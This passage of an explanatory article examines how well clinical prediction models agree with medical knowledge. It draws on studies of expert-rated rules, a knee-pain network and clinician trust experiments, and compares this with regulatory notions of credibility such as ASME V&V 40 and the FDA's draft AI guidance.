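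Deleting rules lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the same data. The researchers also tested the models on two other sets of records from the same hospital. One covered the original patients, but the recorded values of inputs such as heart rate had changed when the maintainers rebuilt the database. The other covered new patients from 2008 to 2012. Deleting the rules with the most disagreement improved the AUC on both sets, but deleting too many lowered it again, as when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left.

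With the restricted set of rules, performance on the rebuilt records stopped improving at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the rebuilt records. Clinical knowledge therefore helped when the data changed between training and use. This is better evidence for robustness than the artificial shortcuts in most other experiments, although rebuilding a database is an unusual kind of change.

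Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by testing on held-out parts of the training data, where the misleading patterns still predict the outcome. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, with enough data, this procedure will set λ to 0 and discard the clinicians' ratings. To find a better setting, developers need data from another place or time.

Later results are more modest. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators, to predict whether staff would successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five clinicians rated 46 rules.

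| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Without the 3 most disputed rules | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Without the 10 most disputed rules | 0.808 | 0.795 |

Deleting three rules produced a statistically significant gain at the second unit, but Digitale and colleagues call it "unlikely to be clinically meaningful". The gain may also be slightly overstated, because this was the best of seven expert-adjusted models and the researchers had no further data for choosing among them.

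The most disputed rule mainly described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of them had the tube successfully removed 12 hours later, but clinicians rated their chances as better than average. The researchers suspect that the clinicians misread the question and imagined children whom a doctor had already judged ready to have the tube removed. The training data were misleading too, because the success rate for this group was 20% in later patients at the same unit and 40% at the second unit. Removing the rule may have helped even if the clinicians objected to it for the wrong reason.

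In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' reviews to reduce 389 rules for an intensive-care alarm to 180, and retrained the system at the same stage. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.52 to 0.56, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clinicians' reviews.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

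In the third conflict, the data exposed a gap in accepted knowledge. Doctors judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, usually with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

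In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions published a test of these explanations. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of how a radiologist would grade the knee. They used data from 4,172 people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it, and kept 1,295 of them for testing.

The study measured pain on a 100-point scale and fitted a regression with two inputs, the patient's group and a measure of how severe the damage was. The weight on group is the difference in pain between patients from different groups with equally severe damage. The table gives this difference in points, first without adjusting for severity.

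| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for standard grade | Adjusted for network's score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network's score explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did (95% interval 3.2 to 11.8). More than half of the gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still matter.

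The network could have got this result by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. But its score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. When they trained the network on data from four of the five study sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

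The make-up of the training data also affected how much of the racial gap the networks explained. Networks trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while those trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much.

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee it was using, so it would not count as credible under the 2018 definition.

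The choice between the standard grade and the network's score could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. In a simulation that required severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified for surgery with the standard grade and 22% with the network's score. The study could not show whether surgery would help these additional patients.

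### The objection from mistaken knowledge

A method that rewards agreement with accepted knowledge will preserve any errors or gaps in that knowledge. As a check on their software, the researchers trained the knee network to reproduce radiologists' grades, and its output accounted for 87% of the variation in those grades. The network was accurate by the usual standards and agreed with the experts, but even a perfect copy of the grades would explain only 9% of the racial gap in pain.

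One reply is that a model can let the data override expert knowledge. The EYE penalty allows this, and the knee network shows how well it can work. The network was trained mainly to predict pain, but also to predict the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, so accepted knowledge guided it without limiting what it could find.

This reply is limited because data expose some errors much more easily than others, as the simulations with mistaken experts, the shuffled lists and the reversed constraints showed. The data must also include an outcome that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. Patients' own reports of pain provided one, whereas radiologists' grades would not have.

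Following the data would have been dangerous for patients with asthma. More records from the same hospitals would only have made the pattern more certain. The EYE penalty wouldn't have helped either, because asthma is a known factor and the penalty ignores the sign of its weight. A monotonicity constraint would have ruled out the negative weight, and in a logistic regression the best remaining fit would then give asthma a weight of zero. This is like deleting the asthma term, except that fitting would also adjust the other weights, so some of the pattern could return through inputs such as wheezing.

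It is better to investigate a disagreement before deciding which side to trust. In each of the three cases, the answer depended on information that was in neither the model nor the experts' first judgement. The pneumonia team asked how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, Gennatas and colleagues found out which patients had a breathing tube, and the knee researchers used patients' reports of pain. An automatic penalty for disagreement leaves out this step. Applied to the 12 most disputed intensive-care rules, it would suppress the six on which the clinicians were probably mistaken along with the three that reflected faults in the data.

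Investigating a conflict is feasible when a model has 46 or 126 rules, but much less feasible when it has thousands of inputs. Somebody also has to notice the conflict first, and nobody would have had a reason to look further if a network had copied the radiologists' grades.

### When agreement is independent evidence

Agreement between a model and medical experts is stronger evidence when the data and the experts are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model has the wrong direction for one factor in ten, and experts are also wrong about one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are correct for 81% of factors and both are wrong for 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If the same cause produces all their mistakes, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, which is no better than either alone.

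Knowledge from randomised trials, laboratory work or hospitals with different routines comes closest to the first case. Such evidence supports the link between antibiotics and *C. difficile*. Similarly, the clinicians in the intensive-care study could spot the miscoded coma scores because they had learned at the bedside, not from that database, what a coma score means.

A list of known factors from published studies may be less independent of the training data. By the end of 2018, the database that Gennatas and colleagues used had more than ten thousand citations, and researchers had largely ignored its miscoded coma scores. If a developer takes known factors from studies of that database and trains a model on the same database, the miscoding can affect both the list and the model.

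Clinicians' decisions can also become part of the outcome. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove a breathing tube, not whether removing it would have succeeded. The clinicians who rated the rules worked in the units that supplied the data. Their ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the rules' success rates, but part of this agreement may be only because they recognised their own habits. The method can't correct this shared bias. Because it divides by the spread of the ratings, it penalises a rule most heavily when the clinicians are unanimous.

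Doctors' expectations could also distort records of *C. difficile* infection. If doctors expect the infection mainly in patients on antibiotics, they may test those patients more often and miss cases in others. The records will then exaggerate the effect of antibiotics, and a model trained on those records will agree with the doctors. To find out how much of that agreement comes from testing habits, a hospital could test a random sample of patients with diarrhoea, whether or not they had taken antibiotics.

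## What clinicians do when shown more and less credible models

Agreement with medical knowledge might also determine whether anyone uses a model. Wyatt and Altman argued in 1995 that doctors ignore models they don't believe, but they had no survey or experiment to show it. Since then, researchers have asked experts how willing they would be to follow a model, had them choose between two models, and measured whether explanations change their diagnoses. These methods don't show what doctors do on a ward, where a doctor who rated a model highly on a questionnaire may still ignore its alerts when busy.

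### Rating rules for dementia

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, showed experts rules that a program had learned from two data sets, one on dementia screening and one on the risk of intellectual disability. The program learned some rules with monotonicity constraints and others without. The constrained rules were at least as accurate, and the experts were on average more willing to use them.

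An earlier dementia study by the same team, *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997), shows how large the difference in willingness can be. The program learned rules to separate people with mild impairment from healthy people, using their age, sex, education and answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation. It built each rule by adding one condition at a time. Few patients were left to learn from when it added the last conditions, so those conditions could reflect chance patterns. One rule classified people as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

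To stop the rules from treating signs of health as signs of impairment, or the reverse, the researchers specified which answers could count as each. These constraints hardly changed accuracy, which averaged 90.7% with them and 90.6% without them over 50 divisions of the data. Without the constraints, the average list of rules had 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which interpreted an answer in the wrong direction.

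The researchers then printed 16 lists of each kind on separate sheets, shuffled them, and gave them to two neurologists. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| Neurologist | Mean rating, unconstrained | Mean rating, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked on the project for about a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Had no part in the project and did not know its aims | 0.25 | 2.38 |

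Both differences were statistically significant. The second neurologist's ratings are more convincing, because the first knew that the researchers wanted comprehensible rules. Removing the conditions that made no sense made the refusal to use the rules less firm, but a rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still low.

The ratings correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions than with the total number of conditions in the list. For wrong-way conditions, the correlation had an absolute value of 0.43 for one neurologist and 0.62 for the other, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for the total. The significance tests account for variation between lists but not between doctors, so the study provides little evidence about neurologists other than these two.

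### The best-liked equation was the least accurate

In an experiment outside medicine, people preferred a worse model. Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, fitted equations that predict a baseball player's salary from the previous season's statistics. Ordinary regression gave negative weights to batting average, doubles and triples, so its equation predicts a lower salary for a player who hits more doubles or triples if his other statistics are the same.

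The researchers compared five ways of fitting the equation. One, independent sign regression, finds the best fit in which every weight has the same sign as it would if that statistic were the only input. Another, mean coefficient regression, fits each statistic separately and averages the results, so it keeps every statistic and gives each the expected sign. Two others add statistics one at a time, one with a rule about signs and one without. Forty-seven students who knew baseball rated, from −3 to +3, how willing they would be to use three equations of each kind for a rough estimate of a salary.

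| Method | Mean rating | Weights with the wrong sign | Typical error on new players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficient regression | 0.85 | 0 | $983,000 |
| Independent sign regression | 0.60 | 0 | $925,000 |
| One at a time, with sign rule | −0.11 | 0 | $913,000 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.82 | 3 | $935,000 |
| One at a time, no sign rule | −1.09 | 1 | $915,000 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. As expected, students disliked equations whose weights had the wrong sign, but they gave the highest average rating to the least accurate equations. The lead of these equations over those from independent sign regression was not statistically significant, but the students clearly didn't penalise them for predicting badly. On a data set about cars' fuel consumption, the method that produced them had about three times the mean squared error of ordinary regression.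 Pazzani and Bay suspect that people notice the sign of a weight and perhaps its rough size, but see no reason to think people can tell which of two similar equations fits the data better.

The students also seem to have disliked short equations. The two methods that added statistics one at a time produced the shortest equations, and their equations got lower ratings than the longer ones with correct signs. If doctors feel the same way, they may prefer a model that gives weight to all the known factors over one in which LASSO has kept only a few. However, the students were taking an artificial intelligence course, and their answers didn't affect anyone's health.

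### Choosing between two prostate cancer models

Vallon and colleagues asked six clinicians with expertise in prostate cancer to choose between their constrained and unconstrained survival models. The clinicians knew that the study was about aligning models with clinical experience, but not how the two models differed. For each patient, they saw the two models' SHAP charts side by side and chose the better prediction.

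A SHAP chart shows how much each input moves a patient's prediction away from the model's average prediction. Suppose a model uses only age and cancer stage, and its average prediction is a 75% chance of survival. For one patient, it predicts 65% from age alone, 70% from stage alone and 55% from both. Adding age first lowers the prediction by 10 points, and adding it after stage lowers it by 15, so age's contribution is the average of the two, −12.5 points. Stage's contribution, calculated the same way, is −7.5 points. Together they account for the 20-point difference between 75% and 55%. The chart draws each contribution as a bar, and the bar's direction shows whether the input raises or lowers the predicted chance of survival. The clinicians saw the five largest contributions in each model, with the patient's values for those inputs.

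The researchers also calculated the SHAP distance between the two explanations for each patient, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the models' contributions. If a second model also predicts 55% for the patient above, but with −5 for age and −15 for stage, the distance is 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 points. Two models can therefore predict the same risk for a patient and still have a large SHAP distance.

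The researchers set up the experiment to make differences easy to see. They trained the models on only 400 patients because, at that sample size, the two kinds performed about equally well but behaved differently. From 150 pairs of models, they picked nine at random from the quarter with the largest average distances. For each pair, they selected 24 patients, half of them from those whose explanations diverged most. Each clinician watched a ten-minute video, took a short test on reading the charts, and judged 36 patients.

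The clinicians had no overall preference. They chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, 95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They were not very sure of their choices, with an average confidence of about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they picked.

### How a preference can appear without a majority

The clinicians were nevertheless more likely to choose the constrained model when the two explanations differed more. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for SHAP distance was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34.

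The two results are compatible because one is an average and the other is a slope. For example, if the clinicians judged equal numbers of patients at four distances spaced one unit apart, a slope of 0.2947 would fit them choosing the constrained model 37%, 44%, 51% and 59% of the time, which averages 48%.

Vallon and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign that clinicians can recognise the better-aligned model more easily when the difference is large. The overall percentage doesn't fit this interpretation very well. If clinicians guessed when the charts were similar and recognised the constrained model when they differed, the four percentages would be more like 50%, 57%, 64% and 71%, and their average would be about 61%, well above the upper end of the interval. In the first example, clinicians prefer the unconstrained model when the charts are similar, and nobody has explained why.

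The data are also consistent with a much weaker slope, which would remove the puzzle. The coefficient's standard error is 0.137, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. At 0.03, clinicians would choose the constrained model close to 50% of the time. The simple averages also point to a weak relationship. The mean distance was 5.42 when clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 when they chose the other, and the intervals around these means overlap widely. The relationship became significant in a regression that adjusted for which of the nine pairs of models had produced the charts.

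That regression did not adjust for which clinician was choosing. If one of the six always favoured charts with age at the top, that habit would affect 36 of the 216 choices. The p-value and the interval around 47.7% therefore probably understate the uncertainty about clinicians in general. Only one clinician made the choice for each patient, so the study can't show whether two clinicians would have chosen the same way. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these six had no strong preference, but a larger study would have to test whether the slope holds.

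The charts may also have hidden the main difference between the models. A monotonicity constraint governs how the prediction changes as an input rises, but a chart for one patient shows the input at a single value. A model that predicts better survival at a later stage than at an earlier one may still produce a sensible chart for each patient. The error is obvious in a curve of predicted survival against stage, but the clinicians did not see one. The neurologists in the dementia study had an easier task because a condition that pointed the wrong way was written out in words.

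### Whether explanations change diagnoses

Hospitals usually give doctors on a ward one model, perhaps with an explanation, and the doctors decide whether to follow it. Most experiments on this decision compare a model with and without explanations, rather than a more credible model with a less credible one. They are still relevant because a model's reasons can influence doctors only if they see them.

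In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

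Showing clinicians an ordinary model's predictions with explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians need better tools that show them why a model makes a particular decision.

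This result weakens one argument for leaving clinicians to judge a model's credibility, which is that doctors who see the billing model's reasons will reject its predictions. If clinicians often fail to do that, developers have to find and remove bad reasons before the model reaches the ward.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% of the time with a model's prediction. Adding a map of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the additional gain was not statistically significant.

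Other studies are more favourable, but the result can depend on the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports improved accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people defer more to the advice improves their accuracy, so a confident tone or an official logo might work as well as a sound explanation. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different consequences and recommend testing it.

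*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covers a study that did include both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. This was one of 11 studies, out of 57 in the review, in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. Three of those 11 still found that clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much, particularly when its explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

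Explanations don't always increase trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that trust rose when explanations were clear, short and clinically relevant. Explanations that were confusing or took a lot of effort to read had no effect on trust or lowered it. The same article describes mixed results from *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Explanations helped less experienced staff and were useful in ambiguous cases, but they took time and could encourage confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for existing beliefs.

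### Good reasons for a wrong prediction

Credible reasons don't guarantee a correct prediction. Most hospital patients on high-risk antibiotics never get *C. difficile*, so even the antibiotic model will raise many false alarms, with the same reason shown for false alarms as for true ones. A doctor who checks only whether the reason makes sense will accept both. In Shao and colleagues' blood-clot experiment, the quality of the explanations would not have warned anyone about the inaccurate systems.

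Whether the extra trust helps depends on how well doctors would do without the model. Suppose the antibiotic and billing models give the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Doctors distrust the billing model and follow 50 of its recommendations, without being able to tell which are right. They find the antibiotic model's reasons convincing and follow 90.

| Model | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
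|---|---|---|
| Billing model | 40 | 10 |
| Antibiotic model | 72 | 18 |

The more credible model leads doctors to follow 32 more right recommendations and 8 more wrong ones. Its credibility produces four more correct decisions if they would have been right about 28 of those 40 patients on their own, but four more errors if they would have been right about 36. Credibility would improve doctors' judgement as well as their compliance only if the reasons helped them follow a larger share of the right recommendations than of the wrong ones.

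An experiment can separate these effects by keeping the recommendation fixed and changing only the reasons. If clinicians trust a recommendation just as much with a nonsensical explanation, they aren't using the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test on ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first by themselves, then with the model's suggested dose, and finally with an explanation as well. The researchers had secretly replaced the real explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible case.

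Ten cases are enough to try out this method but too few to measure its effect reliably. The opposite combination, a wrong dose with a plausible explanation, is more dangerous because the explanation would not alert the clinician to the error. A full test would pair both right and wrong recommendations with plausible and implausible explanations, and count how often clinicians follow the recommendation in each of the four combinations.

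### From stated trust to use on a ward

Clinicians often mention agreement with medical knowledge when researchers ask what would make them use a model. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, cite interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues in which clinicians said that alignment with their own judgement often determined whether they kept using and trusting a model. One junior clinician said that a number without an explanation would still be usable but would count for less in the decision. In a 2026 study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said they would need to see that a system matched clinical reasoning before they trusted it, and wanted to use it alongside their usual methods at first.

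"Alignment with their own judgement" can mean that the model's reasons are medically sound, which is close to credibility, or that the model reaches the conclusion the doctor had already reached. Doctors might happily keep using a model that always matched their conclusions, but it could never correct them. The interviews don't show which kind of agreement matters more.

Clinicians can also report high willingness to use a model without comparing it with another. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for heartbeat recordings. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They saw no reports from a less credible model, so the ratings can't show that credible reasons affected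 their answers. The paper describes the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

Clinicians' first impressions of a model may also fade. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), an interview study with critical-care clinicians in Australia, distinguishes initial trust from trust that develops over time. Explanations can support initial trust by making a tool look useful, but later trust depends on how useful the tool turns out to be. The people who rated the dementia rules and those who chose between the prostate models had never used the models on patients.

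Researchers have observed some models with explanations in real use. The eight studies with a low risk of bias in the 2026 review of medical imaging include prospective deployments. But none of the experiments on rules, charts and explanations compared more and less credible versions of the same model on a ward, so they can't show that agreement with medical knowledge leads to adoption.

Anyone could inspect the weights of the Michigan infection score, but once it was in use, some of the practitioners Tang and colleagues interviewed tended to ignore its alerts, and most couldn't recall what the alerts contained. Giving more recognisable reasons is unlikely to persuade doctors who don't read them. We can't tell from the interviews whether a less credible score would have fared even worse. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign wards to one of two equally accurate versions, one credible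 and one not, and record how often staff act on correct and incorrect alerts from each.

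## What regulators and modelling standards mean by credibility

Engineers and regulators also use "credibility" to mean trust in a model's performance for a stated use, justified by evidence that need not include agreement with medical knowledge.

### An engineering standard for simulations

This second meaning comes from computer simulation. Suppose a manufacturer calculates whether a new hip implant will crack after years of walking, and wants a regulator to accept the calculation in place of some laboratory tests. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a standard for assessing such calculations, ASME V&V 40, and its current approach dates from 2018. "V&V" stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with measurements.

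Under the standard, the amount of evidence a model needs depends on its "model risk", which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. If the manufacturer also tests fifty real implants in a laboratory, the calculation has less influence and needs less evidence, but the consequence stays the same because a cracked implant would be just as harmful.

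Engineers build simulations like this one from the laws of mechanics, so the equations already reflect established knowledge. A machine learning model may contradict that knowledge because it can fit any pattern in the data. *In silico trials*, a step-by-step guide to credibility assessment, calls the standard a solid basis for physics-based models of medical devices but advises caution with other types of model, including machine learning.

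### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the standard's main ideas for AI in a 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers models that produce information for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs and biological products, so it does not apply to a hospital's own infection score.

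The first three steps are to define the question, describe the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), and assess the model risk. The FDA illustrates them with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that those at low risk can go home. Drug B comes in vials, and the manufacturer wants to use a model to check from images that each vial is properly filled.

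| Step | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Who is at low risk and can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| 2. Context of use | The model alone decides | The model checks every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| 3. Model risk | High (high influence, high consequence) | Medium (low influence, high consequence) |

In step 4, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility. The plan describes the inputs and how the developer selected them, the training data, and the tests. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial or health care system. If people will use the model's output to make the decision, the tests should measure how well the people and the model perform together.

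The FDA also wants a confidence interval for every performance estimate, which would be important for Drug A. If the model classed 100 test participants as low-risk and none of them had the reaction, the 95% interval for the true rate would still reach 3.6%, compared with 0.4% if there were 1,000 participants. The agency expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but sets no numerical limits, so the company would have to justify its own.

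Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to document the results, including any departures from the plan. In step 7, the company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate for its intended use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce safeguards, or try another modelling approach. It can also revise or abandon the intended use. For Drug A, the company might have a doctor examine each low-risk participant before they leave.

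None of the seven steps requires or recommends checking that the model's reasons agree with medical knowledge. The closest passage is a footnote on bias, in which the FDA warns that a model can learn features of particular patient groups that "have little to do with generalizable patient anatomy, physiology, or condition". The agency gives this as a reason to describe the data carefully, but doesn't ask for a test of the model's weights. It does call for subject matter expertise, but to judge the model risk rather than the model's reasons.

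A company could submit agreement with medical knowledge as evidence, because the draft counts "any evidence that could support the credibility of an AI model output". Tests with constructed patients could qualify for the same reason. A reviewer might also ask why the list of inputs includes a billing entry. But a company could follow all seven steps without addressing agreement with medical knowledge.

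### Still a draft in October 2026

The FDA had not issued a final version of its 2025 draft by 20 October 2026, the date of the latest entries in its list *Newly Added Guidance Documents*. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also still describes the document as a draft. Even a final version would not be binding.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for AI in drug development. One calls for validation in proportion to the context of use and the model risk, so the draft's central idea has spread beyond the United States. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that the FDA's drug centre was also planning guidance on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Anyone searching for the final version of the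 draft may need a different term, because an executive order has led the FDA (2026) to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### A consensus on machine learning predictors

Specialists in "in silico" medicine, which uses computer models to study patients and treatments, have tried to extend the engineering approach to machine learning. In *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors*, which 35 experts supported, Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025) define credibility as knowledge of the error in a model's output for any possible input. Knowing this error completely would take infinitely many experiments, so they propose a way to estimate it.

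The developer first decides how large an error the intended use can tolerate. They then measure the true values, with an error at least ten times smaller than that limit, and compare the predictions with them. Next, they divide the prediction error among its possible sources, such as noisy inputs or a poor choice of model, and check whether each part is distributed as expected. Finally, they look for biases that might appear only in routine use.

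This standard is demanding because the error has to stay below the limit at every point tested, not just on average. It is also hard to apply to a clinical risk score. If a model gives a patient a 4.3% risk of infection, no instrument can measure that patient's true risk, and a developer can observe only whether the patient became infected. Aldieri and colleagues focus on quantities that can be measured on a scale, and expect other outcomes to pose practical difficulties but no conceptual ones. That seems too optimistic for individual risks. A developer can compare predicted risks with outcomes in groups of patients, but this doesn't give the error for each patient.

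They go further than the FDA on medical knowledge, writing that prediction requires "some causal knowledge" of the system. Physics-based models get this knowledge from established laws, while machine learning relies on "implicit" knowledge that may be hidden in the training data. To gain confidence that a correlation in the data is causal, developers have to try to refute it with additional test sets.

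A model can therefore meet this requirement by continuing to predict well, without anyone checking how it reaches its predictions against medical knowledge. The billing model would pass any number of tests on data from hospitals with the same pharmacy software. Aldieri and colleagues call interpretability and explainability desirable, but object that "they will not tell us if and when the predictions are unacceptably wrong". They recommend interpretable models or techniques and see promise in hybrid models that build known physical laws into the training, but they don't make agreement with established knowledge a condition of credibility.

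### Limits on where a model can be trusted

The consensus statement does address the billing model's kind of failure. Aldieri and colleagues point out that a model may omit an important quantity because it was "silent" in the training data, meaning it hardly varied. The choice of pharmacy software is one such quantity. If every training hospital uses the same program, the data can't show that the link between the drug and the bill depends on the software.

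One remedy is to approve a model only for patients like those in the test sets, and to widen the approval as developers test it on more varied patients. Similarly, Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues argue in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* that a machine learning model's credibility extends only to the test sets used, because nobody can be certain that it has the right inputs. They therefore argue that developers should keep retesting the model after release.

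The other remedy is a "safety layer", which compares each new patient with the patients in the training and test data. If the patient looks too different, the system gives a warning or makes no prediction. This could detect the change of pharmacy software, because a patient with the antibiotic but no billing entry would have been rare in the training data. But the system would have to keep collecting the antibiotic input, which the billing model doesn't use. Aldieri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that needs only five of twenty quantities would still require all twenty for every patient in the training and test sets.

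In a third sense, "credibility" is a score for how far to trust a single prediction. *Trust but Verify* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) derives such scores by weighing how much a change to the input would improve the model's fit against the size of the change required. *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* (2018) applies credibility thresholds to individual predictions of whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, correct predictions generally had higher scores than wrong ones. These scores can help a doctor decide when to ignore a model, but a prediction can score well even if the model based it on a billing entry.

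### Guidelines for prediction studies

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging a model's quality, risk of bias and applicability. Both guidelines are widely used in clinical prediction research, but neither is designed to certify that the way a model reaches its predictions agrees with medical knowledge. Full reporting of a model's inputs and their weights can make it possible to check this agreement.

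Other modellers use "credible" in a sense closer to the 2018 definition. In *From FAIR to CURE*, Sauro, Agmon and colleagues (2025) propose guidelines for mechanistic models, which represent the parts of a biological system and the processes between them. They describe credibility as "a perceived measure of believability". Their example of a model that predicted accurately but was not credible is a system that detected covid-19 from chest X-rays. They say it used a code for the hospital rather than the medical features of the images, and that this worked because one hospital had more covid-19 patients than the other.

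### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose that in the Drug A example, the reaction mainly affects people with poor kidney function, and that doctors already know this. Suppose also that the laboratory automatically repeats any abnormal kidney test, so almost everyone with poor kidney function has a "repeat test" flag in their record.

The company trains two simple models. One keeps participants in hospital if their kidney function is poor, and the other keeps them if they have the flag. In a test on 2,000 participants from an earlier trial, 40 of whom had the reaction, each model sends home 1,500 people, including one who had the reaction. The company requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the reaction rate among those sent home to be below 0.5%.

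The third row of the table covers another invented drug, Drug C, with the same limit. Kidney function is also a known factor for the reaction to Drug C, but it predicts that reaction less well, and no other model does better.

| Model | Reactions among 1,500 sent home | Upper end of 95% interval | Below the company's limit? | Credible by the 2018 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, kidney function | 1 | 0.37% | yes | yes |
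| Drug A, repeat-test flag | 1 | 0.37% | yes | no |
| Drug C, kidney function | 12 | 1.4% | no | yes |

The flag model could satisfy the FDA's framework if the rest of the evidence is adequate. It fails the 2018 definition because it relies entirely on an input that no expert would list. If the new trial uses a laboratory that doesn't repeat tests, nobody will have the flag, and the model will classify everyone as safe to send home. Among 2,000 similar participants, about 40 would then have a life-threatening reaction outside hospital, compared with about one if the company had used kidney function instead.

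The company might discover this in step 4, because the FDA asks it to explain why the test data apply to the intended use. But it would have to know or find out that the two laboratories work differently. A doctor who read the model's weights could question the flag without knowing anything about the new laboratory.

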